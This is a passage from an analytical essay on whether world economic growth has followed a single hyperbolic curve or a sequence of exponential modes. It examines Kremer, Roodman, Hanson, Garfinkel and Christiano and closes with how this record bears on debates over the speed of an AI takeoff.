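| 1400–1700 | 350 to 610 | 0.185% | 300 | 230 |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.389% | 100 | 100 |

The line fits the eighteenth century very well and the ancient world badly. The early errors barely affect the regression because it measures them in percentage points. Growth of 0.058% a year instead of the predicted 0.007% makes a huge difference over four thousand years, but the gap is tiny compared with the swings in growth rates in recent centuries. Kremer suggests that growth before 200 BCE may have been faster than the model predicts because people were settling new land.

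The series does not show steady acceleration within the farming era either. Population tripled in the eight centuries before 200 BCE, then grew only 2.3-fold over the next sixteen centuries. Part of the increase after 1400 was recovery from the Black Death. From 1300 to 1700, growth averaged 0.13% a year, no faster than between 1000 and 200 BCE.

Kremer responds that such fluctuations average out over long enough periods. He calculates growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073% from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled well before industrialization. But the comparison depends on its starting date. In the same data, growth from 5000 BCE to 1 CE was 0.071% a year, almost identical to the later rate. The doubling comes almost entirely from the near-standstill between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, the period with the least reliable data.

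Roodman also makes a more technical objection, that Kremer's regression leaves out the later effects of a shock. A plague early in a century leaves fewer people, which in Kremer's theory slows growth for the rest of the century. But his regression just adds one random error to each period's average growth. Roodman's own model lets shocks at every moment affect later growth, which makes the statistics more coherent but cannot correct a wrong population figure.

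### A test with separated regions

Kremer's other test needs much less data. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and mostly from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans arrived.

Among regions that had long been isolated from one another, the larger ones had denser populations and more advanced technology by 1500. Kremer estimates that the Old World then had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Old World also led in technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about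 four thousand years after the sea cut it off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the technological ranking of the four regions that were still inhabited would have matched their ranking by size only one time in 24.

This is better evidence for Kremer's mechanism than his regression, because it does not use the ancient population series to rank the regions. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and soil. The quantitative fit is also poor. When Kremer chose the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, the model predicted a population density for the Americas about a sixth of his estimate. The parameter also had to be about six times the value from his regression. He could narrow the gap by assuming that more people were alive in 10,000 BCE and by treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

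The ranking also can't show whether progress was smooth. If technology advanced only in rare leaps, and larger populations made each leap sooner, the Old World would still have come first and Tasmania last.

### Garfinkel's review

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel examined the quality of the data and the pattern in it, and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains the record at least as well as a continuing trend.

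He thinks Kremer's main regression shows only that the growth rate increased at some point. A population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year would also produce a positive exponent. Roodman thinks this criticism is overstated, because Kremer also checked whether the errors around his line looked random, and a badly wrong model would usually fail such checks.

Garfinkel therefore left out the modern surge and fitted the equation to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, so he could not distinguish it from zero, the value for exponential growth. When he gave longer periods more weight, the exponent was above zero for most of the series, but that result depended mainly on the single period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

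Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong threshold. Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as B = 1, but growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero. The range from −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's value and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55, but it includes slight deceleration, steady exponential growth, and hyperbolic growth in which each doubling raises the growth rate by about 40%. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis. He also gave his own regression little weight because the data were so poor.

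Garfinkel hoped to learn more from archaeology. Researchers can radiocarbon-date charcoal and human remains, count how many come from each century, and use the counts as a rough guide to population. In the studies he read, which included work on China, many regions had a sharp burst of growth followed by a flat or falling population. The researchers often linked the burst to the start of intensive farming. Averaged over the few thousand years around a burst, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE, which suggests there was little steady acceleration in between.

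Paul Christiano doubted that radiocarbon could measure such changes, because people leave different remains when they change how they live. A farming village might produce more charcoal per person than a hunting camp. He also asked whether researchers defined "intensive agriculture" independently or simply dated it from when growth took off. Garfinkel didn't know. He gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data were almost useless for deciding between steady acceleration and a few large transitions.

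Christiano thought that only China's population series could count as evidence by itself. In Kremer's version, China had 42 million people in 200 BCE and only 50 million a thousand years later. The population then more than doubled to 115 million by 1200, and fell by 30% over the next two centuries. Christiano thinks continuous acceleration fits if one averages over several periods and allows for noise. It may, but with swings this large, a stepwise history could fit too.

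### How much depends on the year 1 CE

Christiano's strongest argument for early acceleration uses only a few widely spaced dates, so that short-term noise matters less. Suppose the world grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown by

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000 times

If population had grown as fast before 1 CE as it did between then and 1700, the 170 million people alive in 1 CE would have descended from a world population of about 13,000 in 10,000 BCE. Kremer's figures give 3.6-fold growth from 1 CE to 1700. At that rate, population would have grown about 1,800-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, from roughly 90,000. That is still implausibly small for people spread over six continents, so growth must have been slower, on average, before 1 CE than between then and 1700.

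However, Christiano conceded that the argument was fragile. If the figure for 1 CE is too low and the world only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which he called far more plausible. He provisionally accepted that errors of this size could leave no basis for inferring that growth accelerated between the farming and industrial revolutions.

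The error in the population estimate for 1 CE would not have to be very large to create a false appearance of acceleration. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, about 230 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, the average growth rate was the same before and after 1 CE. That middle figure is 36% higher than McEvedy and Jones's estimate, and lower than both Clark's and Durand's.

Christiano pointed out that discarding the data for 1 to 1500 also removes evidence against steady acceleration, because growth in those centuries was slower than a smooth curve would predict. He thinks discarding the data mostly returns people to their prior beliefs, and he and Garfinkel disagree about what those should be.

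The data for the years after 1500 are better but not good. Garfinkel is confident that the world grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but not about the exact shape of the rise. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

Holden Karnofsky has used the long-run growth record to argue that explosive growth is plausible. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls that record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. This seems fair for the whole record but too generous for the farming era alone, because the figures for that era are compatible with slow acceleration, steady growth, or bursts separated by long plateaus.

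### When growth began in England

Economic historians have much better evidence for a few countries. The most useful recent study, *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), estimates productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. It uses wages and population, two of the best-recorded series for the period.

The simplest version of their model has the same production equation as Kremer's. If employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, then

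W = α · A · (T/p)^(1−α)

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, T is the fixed amount of land and p is population. More people on the same land means lower wages unless productivity rises. The Black Death of 1348 shows how strong this effect is, because it killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. Once the effect of population is known, any remaining change in wages indicates a change in productivity.

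Bouscasse and colleagues show that between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose substantially. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If methods had improved in the meantime, the same number of people should have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level that the old relationship between population and wages would predict.

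Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that productivity growth was zero from 1250 to 1590, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Several versions of their paper give the same starting date for growth but different rates. The first draft gave 4% per decade until 1810 and then a rapid acceleration, according to Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021). A later draft (2023) gave 3% per decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770.

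The size of the second step, around 1810, also depends on how the model treats land. Steam engines let people get energy from coal instead of from fields and forests, so land became less important to production after 1760. If the model leaves out this change, it attributes more of the Industrial Revolution to productivity, and the step becomes much larger.

Other historians' figures differ considerably. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow, steady growth in British income per person from 1270 onwards. But income per person can rise without better methods, for example when a plague leaves more land for each survivor. Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

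On their figures, productivity in England began to grow in about 1600, after more than three centuries at a standstill. The growth rate jumped fairly abruptly, but only to about 0.2% a year, and it took another two centuries to reach 0.5%, so the move from stagnation to modern growth took more than one step.

The standstill in productivity before 1600 does not contradict Kremer. His population figures for 1200 to 1500, assuming a land share of one-third, imply productivity growth of only about 0.2% per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues note that such slow growth is within their margin of error.

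The increase in productivity growth after 1600 is harder to reconcile with a smooth curve. World population was about twice as large between 1600 and 1800 as between 1200 and 1500, so with B = 1, productivity growth should have roughly doubled. In England, it rose to about ten times the rate that Kremer's figures imply for the earlier period. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking for causes in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, such as printing and literacy, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, or the expansion of trade.

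But England was one small country, and Kremer's theory is about the whole world. If growth began abruptly in different countries at different times, the total could still have risen smoothly. The figures for most other countries before 1800 are too poor to show whether it did.

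## Does one curve or a sequence of growth modes fit the record better?

Neither model is clearly better. Robin Hanson's growth modes fit the reconstructed record of world output much more closely than a simple hyperbola does, but they have eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three. David Roodman's version of the hyperbola, which allows for random shocks, has four. It fits most of the last 12,000 years well, but underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it after 1960. Because the population figures before 1500 could be badly wrong, much of the disagreement is about which kind of history seems more plausible before looking at the data.

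### Hanson's modes

Historians often divide the human past into hunting, farming and industry. As far as Hanson knew, nobody had turned that division into a formal model of world output, so he built one in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). The numbers below come from the paper's May 2000 draft unless another version is mentioned.

His version of De Long's series, with newer and partly genetic estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE, has 54 points and begins two million years ago, with about ten thousand human ancestors. He tried two ways of combining exponentials. One simply adds four of them together. The other, which he prefers, joins three of them with the formula

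C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, the total is just whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches at once. As a approaches zero, the changeover becomes endlessly slow. To add a third mode, Hanson puts the result back into the formula with a second value of a. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, and use it to describe how easily one thing can replace another.

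| Mode | Doubling time, three joined modes | Becomes the largest | Doubling time, four added terms | Becomes the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | none | none | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The unnamed term has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thinks it is needed only because simple addition makes the move from farming to industry too sudden, and an extra term smooths it out. Hanson's December version (2000) keeps both models, each with an average error below 2%. According to its summary, each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the mode before.

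The model treats the economy's growth rate as a weighted average of the old rate and the new one, with the weight on the new rate rising along an S-shaped curve. That weight takes about 6.3/a doublings of the new mode to rise from 10% to 90%, where a is a fitted parameter. The best-fitting value of a for the arrival of farming is 2.4, which gives a transition of fewer than three doublings, or about 2,400 years. For the arrival of industry it is 0.094, which gives about 67 doublings, or some 425 years, from the early nineteenth century to the 2230s.

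The transition to farming took more years than the transition to industry, but it was sharp compared with how slowly the farming economy grew. Hanson's explanation is that hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, so one had to replace the other. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farming released workers for factories and factories supplied farmers with better tools.

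Hanson later wrote in *The Growth Groove Game*, on Overcoming Bias, that the changes to farming and industry were both quick, each taking much less time than one doubling of the old mode. This is plainly true of farming but doubtful for industry, because the transition takes 425 years on his preferred fit, nearly half of a farming doubling.

That fit also predicted faster growth than has occurred so far. It puts the world only halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, and Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* repeated in 2004 that the transition was unfinished and that the doubling time was slowly approaching six years. These parameters imply world growth of about 5% in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2026, but actual growth in 2026 is a little over 3%. Adding the roughly 0.7 percentage points a year that De Long's series allows for new kinds of goods still leaves growth below 4%.

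### How much the close fit is worth

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for the three joined modes and 1.8% for the four added terms. The best simple hyperbola has an average error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004.

These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output, since they can hardly be percentages of output itself. In Kremer's figures, population tripled between 1000 and 200 BCE, while a mode that doubles every 909 years grows by only 84% in that time. Hanson's curve must therefore miss at least one of those dates by more than 20%, and the figures contain other swings of similar size. If the percentages do refer to the logarithm, then at a time when the world could support 100 million people at subsistence, an error of 1.7% means a gap of about 37%, and an error of 10% means the hyperbola is off by a factor of six.

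The three joined modes need eight parameters (three starting sizes, three growth rates and two values of a). A sum of four terms also needs eight, a size and a rate for each. A simple hyperbola needs only three (the scale exponent B, a speed and an end date). Extra parameters always improve a fit, so statisticians penalise them. If the 54 errors were independent, though, no standard penalty for five more parameters would cancel an improvement this large.

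The 54 data points in Hanson's series are not independent. Hanson says the main errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so several neighbouring points are too high or too low together, and the series contains much less information than 54 independent measurements would. The hunting mode depends on very little data. Its two-parameter curve passes close to populations of about ten thousand two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE, and the series contains almost no other data that could contradict it.

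The added exponentials are also hard to take literally, because each term has to exist from the beginning, growing at its own rate until it is large enough to notice. If industry was worth several billion people's subsistence in 1903 and had always doubled every 15 years, it was worth one person's in about 1400 and a meaninglessly small fraction of one person's in 10,000 BCE. Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

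Hanson offers some evidence that a fast mode can exist inside a slow economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Perhaps the new mode was a network of specialists exchanging knowledge, which grew at its own rate for a long time before it was big enough to speed up the rest of the economy. Hanson calls this evidence weak, and it is, because many things grow quickly while they are small.

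The comparison with the hyperbola has a more serious problem. Hanson measures how far each figure lies from a fixed curve. Like Kremer's regression, this leaves out the later effects of shocks. After a few plagues, a world that followed a hyperbolic law could end up far from any hyperbola drawn in advance. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complains that researchers usually draw a curve, call the remaining differences errors, and stop there. He says that without a theory of the errors, every curve fits.

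### Roodman's hyperbola with shocks

Roodman's answer is to make the shocks part of the growth process. Roodman finished the paper in June 2020, although it appeared as a preprint only in May 2026, so its data stop at 2019. The equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

where Y is GWP. The first term is the hyperbolic law, with growth that rises as the economy gets larger. The second lets output shrink or grow at a constant rate for other reasons, such as machines wearing out. The third adds a random shock at every instant, and σ (sigma) is its strength. Because each shock changes Y, it affects all later growth.

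Without shocks or depreciation, Y^(−B), where Y is output, falls in a straight line, and output becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. Roodman adds random shocks that make the line wander, so the model gives probabilities for when this happens instead of a fixed date. The shocks represent chance in history: people might have invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, or never. Financial economists use the same mathematics to model interest rates, and it lets Roodman calculate the probability of each path exactly.

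The equation ties the size of the shocks to B, which also controls the acceleration. With B = 0.55, each doubling of output raises the trend growth rate by 46% and the typical shock to growth by about 21%, whether or not real shocks have behaved that way. Roodman warns that this fixed link may distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been.

Roodman fitted his equation to 36 estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE and got a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. To check the method, he simulated 10,000 histories from the fitted equation and estimated B again from each. On average, the estimates almost exactly matched the B used in the simulations, and they varied by about 0.05. Kremer's method, applied to the same histories, gave estimates nearly three times as scattered. The small standard error is therefore reliable if GWP follows Roodman's equation, but the simulations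 cannot show that it does.

Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the range that the fitted model predicts for them. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth would land in that band, so the model apparently predicts a much bumpier history than the data show. Its shocks may be too large, or the people who compiled the ancient figures may have drawn smooth lines between guesses and removed bumps that really happened.

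Because the model predicts such wide ranges, growth should rarely fall outside them, which makes the misses stronger evidence against it. Roodman finds that growth was surprisingly high during the industrial revolution and has been surprisingly low since 1960. Both misses last for several observations in a row, although the model assumes that each shock is independent of the last. Chance could produce these runs, but a change in the underlying process is at least as natural an explanation.

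Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion year of 2047 and a chance of about one in 10⁶⁹ that growth never explodes. No historical record could justify that much confidence. These estimates are calculated on the assumption that the equation is correct and that B has been constant since farming began, and the record since 1960 is the best reason to doubt that B has been constant. Roodman does not expect infinite output either, but reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse.

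Roodman also admits that a single-variable model may be unable to reproduce both the long near-standstill and the recent takeoff. In the older theories, the standstill comes from population and technology counteracting each other, but his equation represents only their combined result.

### How the axes change the picture

On a chart with linear axes, world output looks nearly flat for ten thousand years and then rises steeply at the end. Any accelerating process would look like that, so the chart exaggerates the industrial revolution and is not evidence of a break.

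On a logarithmic vertical axis, each exponential growth mode is a straight line and each change of mode is a bend. This is a fair way to look for breaks within a few centuries. Over ten thousand years, however, the last three centuries take up 3% of the width, and even a smooth hyperbola seems to bend sharply there.

The horizontal axis of Roodman's chart is also logarithmic. It measures the years left until 2050, and it reduces the agricultural and industrial revolutions to "gentle undulations". The century from 1750 to 1850 takes up about a ninth as much width as the nearly twelve thousand years before it, which stretches out the industrial revolution and makes its slope gentler.

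On the same scales, steady exponential growth seems to level off. A farming economy that doubles every 909 years grows 4.6-fold between 4,000 and 2,000 years before the end date. It roughly doubles between 2,000 and 1,000 years before, and grows by less than half between 1,000 and 500 years before, but all three intervals have the same width on the chart. The ecologist Edward Deevey drew a chart of this kind in 1960, with three waves for toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson points out that later writers who drew similar waves took the flat parts for periods of stability, although the curves could have been simple exponentials all along.

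Ron Nielsen, a physicist by training, charts one divided by population over time to argue that growth was hyperbolic throughout and that the industrial revolution did not alter its path. If B is exactly one, this quantity declines in a straight line, so a straight line is a sign of hyperbolic growth. On this view, economists who propose separate mechanisms for an age of stagnation and an age of growth are explaining a transition that never occurred.

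The test is legitimate, and it can be applied to the figures Kremer used. If population followed an unbroken hyperbola, its reciprocal would fall by the same amount each year. With population in billions, the reciprocal fell by about 0.0024 a year between 200 BCE and 1400, by 0.0041 a year from 1400 to 1700, and by 0.0053 a year in the eighteenth century. It still fell by about 0.005 a year in the nineteenth century, so Nielsen is right that world population shows no obvious break during industrialisation. But the annual fall had already roughly doubled between the period before 1400 and the eighteenth century.

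Population data are also poorly suited to detecting the industrial revolution, which at first affected a few countries and later raised incomes more than population. Nielsen makes similar claims about output, but the early output figures are mostly derived from population figures. The work has appeared mainly in preprints and small journals, economists have largely ignored it, and Roodman's list of recent hyperbolic fits omits it. This does not make the arithmetic wrong, but it does mean that few specialists have checked a claim that contradicts most of the literature. A good fit to borrowed and smoothed data is not enough to establish such a claim.

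Plotting the growth rate against the size of the economy avoids choosing an end date. When both axes are logarithmic, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line with an upward slope of B. A sequence of growth modes appears as a staircase, flat while the growth rate is steady and rising at each revolution. When Hanson plots his data this way, they look roughly like stairs, but also noisier, because growth rates magnify errors in the estimated size of the economy.

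### Why a staircase can pass for a hyperbola

A staircase with regular steps follows a sloping line. Suppose every mode multiplies output by the same factor before it ends, and every new mode multiplies the growth rate by another constant factor. The corners of the steps then lie on a hyperbola whose scale exponent is

B = log(increase in growth rate) / log(increase in output)

The steps between growth modes are nearly regular in Hanson's preferred fit. World output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then rose by 7.9 doublings with farming. The ratio of the second number to the first, B, is 0.89. Output doubled 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate rose by 7.2 doublings with industry, for a B of 0.95. Both values are close to the B of about one that von Foerster found by fitting a single curve. Kremer's estimate from population figures up to 1960 was higher, at 1.22.

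His four added terms give a lower B. From farming to industry, by way of the unnamed term, output doubled 10.7 times and the growth rate doubled 5.8 times, so B is about 0.54, almost the same as Roodman's estimate. The close match may be luck, but the models roughly agree because they describe the same increase in growth over the same increase in output. They differ about what happened in between.

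An endless sequence of growth modes would also have a singularity. If each mode lasts for eight doublings and each doubling takes a hundredth as long as in the previous mode, then each mode lasts a hundredth as long as the one before. The lengths of all the modes therefore add up to a finite total, as the doubling times do in hyperbolic growth. Roodman makes the same point about Hanson's model, in which a series of revolutions would produce superexponential growth even though each mode is exponential.

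Hanson describes a mechanism that could make the steps regular. If every economy keeps stumbling on possible new ways to grow, and a larger economy makes more attempts, then the next mode should arrive when the economy reaches a roughly predictable size. This is close to Kremer's theory, in which more people have more ideas, except that in Hanson's mechanism most ideas do little and a very few change the growth rate of the whole economy.

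Two completed or half-completed transitions are too few to show from the totals whether the steps are real, so the evidence has to come from growth within a step. If farming was a true exponential mode, the growth rate should have been about the same in 3000 BCE as in 1000 CE, but the errors in the ancient population figures are too large to tell whether it was.

The centuries after 1300 are more informative. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, fits a hyperbola with B between 0.5 and 0.75 and calculates the date at which output would become infinite, as projected from different points in history. That date should stay fixed if growth is hyperbolic and move later if growth is exponential, because under exponential growth the time remaining never gets shorter. The calculated date is between 1700 and 2000 for the first five centuries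 CE and around 2100 for the next five, so it moved later, as expected in Hanson's farming mode. But from 1300 to 1950 it stayed in the later twentieth century, as expected if growth was hyperbolic.

This pattern fits a mixture of the two views, with little acceleration in the first millennium and a long, fairly smooth acceleration afterwards. It is hard to reconcile with a sudden industrial revolution around 1800, but easier to reconcile with Hanson's preferred fit, in which industry comes in so slowly that the growth rate rises for centuries.

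### Could a smooth cause produce a sudden change?

The choice between one process and several regimes is less sharp in economic theory than in curve fitting. Many economists have modeled the industrial revolution with two ways of producing things, such as farming and manufacturing, where people shift from one to the other as conditions change. Roodman considers Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory," published in 2000, perhaps the most comprehensive theory of this kind.

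The model begins in a Malthusian world where better methods lead to more people, and the larger population gradually speeds up technological change. For a long time this has little visible effect on incomes, but faster change makes old skills less useful and education more valuable. Eventually parents choose to spend more on educating their children. Educated people improve technology faster, which raises the value of education again, and the economy leaves near-stagnation. Later, as in Kremer's fuller model, parents have fewer children and population growth falls.

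The same equations apply throughout, and population and technology build up slowly, without jumps. Yet the economy's behaviour changes, because the forces that used to pull it back to subsistence stop working. Boiling water is a reasonable comparison, since steady heating raises the water's temperature gradually for a long time and then turns it to steam.

Galor and Weil's theory therefore gives some support to both sides. The transition has a cause that built up over thousands of years, as Kremer's followers would expect, but a curve fitted to the earlier period would not have predicted it. The theory also accounts for the slowdown after the 1960s, which a hyperbola cannot do without changing its exponent. But the theory has many parts and was designed to reproduce a history that economists already knew, so its fit to that history is only modest evidence that it is right.

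### The argument over starting assumptions

When the data aren't enough to choose between the models, it matters how plausible each one was beforehand. Paul Christiano, Ben Garfinkel and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued about this at length in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

Christiano argues that a model with three exponentials has more parameters, so any version with specific rates and dates deserves less credence before one looks at the data. He thinks people take the model seriously mainly because of a folk sense that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. In his view, Garfinkel can't use that folk sense to support the model while dismissing the old population figures as folklore. He also thinks the model fits the data since 1500 terribly, and these are the best data available.

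Christiano expects Roodman's model to fit even China's bumpy population series better than the exponentials would, if both models included an account of measurement error. Including one in both would make this a better test than Hanson's, but Christiano gave no results.

Habryka finds counting parameters only mildly persuasive. He says that what we know about similar systems could easily outweigh a few extra parameters, and that he can tell concrete stories about what changed when people began to farm or use machines. The stories he has heard about continuous growth are vaguer and rely on abstractions such as "knowledge" and "capital".

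Christiano replies that having too many competing explanations for breaks leads back to a continuous view of growth. He accepts one good reason to expect a break at the start of farming. If people both find and grow food, and only the amount they grow increases steadily, total food will grow faster once that amount becomes large. He sees no equally simple explanation for the last ten thousand years, only many competing ones.

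Garfinkel finds it easy to believe that the three kinds of society had different maximum growth rates, because they differed in so many other ways. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital, because they had to carry it with them. Farmers could clear land, breed animals and improve crops. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, fast transport, mass education and organised research. He lists several other differences, including the belief that progress is possible.

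Christiano thinks this long list supports the other side. He argues that if seven separate things affect growth, something has to explain why they all changed at once, and that if they changed at different times, their combined effect would rise smoothly. Garfinkel answers that we can know they changed within the same few centuries without knowing why. The changes may also have triggered one another. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable. The machines then made further research worthwhile, and the methods spread abroad.

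That is a good reply to the charge of coincidence, but Christiano identifies its weakness: in Allen's account, trade and wages had been rising well before the machines arrived. That earlier acceleration would matter to anyone trying to forecast faster growth, wherever historians place the tipping point.

Garfinkel also points out that a break need not look like one exponential taking over from another. Industry reached different countries at different times, and sudden changes in fifty countries, spread over two centuries, add up to a gradual change in the world. This answers the criticism that the data since 1500 are too smooth for a break, but it also makes a break much harder to test for with world totals, which Hanson's fits and Roodman's main estimates rely on.

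The alternative Garfinkel considers most likely is messier than Hanson's. Growth within each era may have been irregular, under a rough ceiling that rose when people's way of life changed. No curve represents this view, so nobody can compare its fit to the data with the hyperbola's.

Habryka and Christiano also disagree about what ordinary progress looks like. Habryka thinks most industries, and most people learning a task, improve along S-curves. They make little progress until they find something that works, then improve fast and level off. Christiano sees decades of steady productivity gains in semiconductors, batteries, farming and manufacturing. Another participant pointed to studies of prices that fell exponentially for more than thirty years. Habryka responds that an industry's progress can look steady because its inputs keep getting cheaper, even if its own methods improve in bursts.

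Many small S-curves can add up to a smooth trend. A thousand improvements of 1% each, spread over time, multiply output about 20,000-fold, and nobody would notice any one of them. But if a few improvements are vastly larger than the rest, the total rises in steps, however many small ones there are. Habryka suspects that the sizes are this uneven, which would make the large revolutions larger versions of the small ones. Whether the sizes are that uneven seems to be the right question, but long-run output totals contain too few large steps to answer it.

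By the end of the exchange, the two main positions had moved fairly close together. Christiano thinks continuous growth is very uneven, with accelerations coming at random on a timescale that depends on how fast the economy is already growing. He thinks people may draw boundaries around the fast periods and call them revolutions. Garfinkel considers a noisy hyperbola and a few large transitions about equally plausible, and neither of them would put much confidence in the 2047 date.

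Christiano and Garfinkel still disagree about how to use past growth to forecast future growth. Christiano would use it as a base rate and assign each future doubling of output a significant chance of acceleration, with some allowance for the recent decades of stagnation. Garfinkel thinks growth before and after industrialisation had such different causes that earlier accelerations are weaker evidence about the next one.

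## How is the record used to argue that AI will not bring a sudden jump?

Christiano argues against a sudden jump using the long-run growth record and the claim that people can build a useful weak version of a technology before they can build a strong one. His conclusion depends mostly on that claim and only a little on the growth record. He expects AI to speed up the economy enormously, but through a series of shorter and shorter doublings that people could see happening. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, thinks the decisive change could come with almost no economic warning. The two debated this at length in late 2021.

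### The argument in steps

Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* (2017) lists how long world output has taken to double since the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next about 600. Later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and after 1975 they slowed to 20 years or more. The figures come from De Long's series without its adjustment for new goods. Christiano notes that if you measure history in doublings instead of years, about half of it falls in periods of rapid acceleration. He sketches a future in which doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2 and then 1 year, but says he has little idea whether this will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

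He admits that extending the curve is speculative, but considers it less speculative than assuming the recent slowdown will last forever. A reader replied that growth had fallen from about 6% to 3.5% over three doublings since 1965, which seemed unprecedented.

His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* added the reasoning about AI. Together, the two pieces make roughly this argument:

1. Growth has accelerated for thousands of years because a larger, more advanced economy is better at producing further advances.
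2. Before anyone can build an AI that speeds up research enormously, someone will be able to build one that speeds it up somewhat.
3. Once AI is clearly valuable, many well-funded groups will compete over it, so they will exploit each partial gain as it becomes available.
4. The economy will therefore accelerate visibly before its growth becomes extreme.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander quotes the view that AI that improves AI is "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". AI might first double the speed of AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so he sees no reason for progress to jump when AI takes over the research.

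Christiano and Yudkowsky, in a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, discussed a more exact version of the argument, based on how long a given AI system would need to improve itself to superintelligence. Christiano guesses that this time halves every year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, and a system that needed two years would finish long before anyone built one that needed two hours. The two-hour system would come first only if the time fell that far in less than two years, which Yudkowsky thinks could happen.

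### Why a slow takeoff means faster progress beforehand

Christiano says that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world more and sooner. Suppose superintelligent AI arrives in 2040 either way. The economy of 2038 looks fairly ordinary if takeoff is fast, but if it is slow, weaker AI has already been raising output for years, so the world of 2038 is richer and stranger.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their first debate, Yudkowsky calls this framing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict are also further from today. Yudkowsky is right that the arrival date is not fixed. Christiano's claim holds only when comparing two futures with the same arrival date, but that is the comparison that matters for judging how much warning there will be.

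*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" because "slow" has caused confusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

Whether takeoff is smooth or sharp affects how people should prepare. In a smooth takeoff, researchers can test weaker systems and governments have time to react, whereas safety measures for a sharp takeoff have to be ready beforehand.

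### The doubling test

Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise it could contain the one-year doubling, and practically every takeoff would count as slow. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy is growing at a little over 3%.

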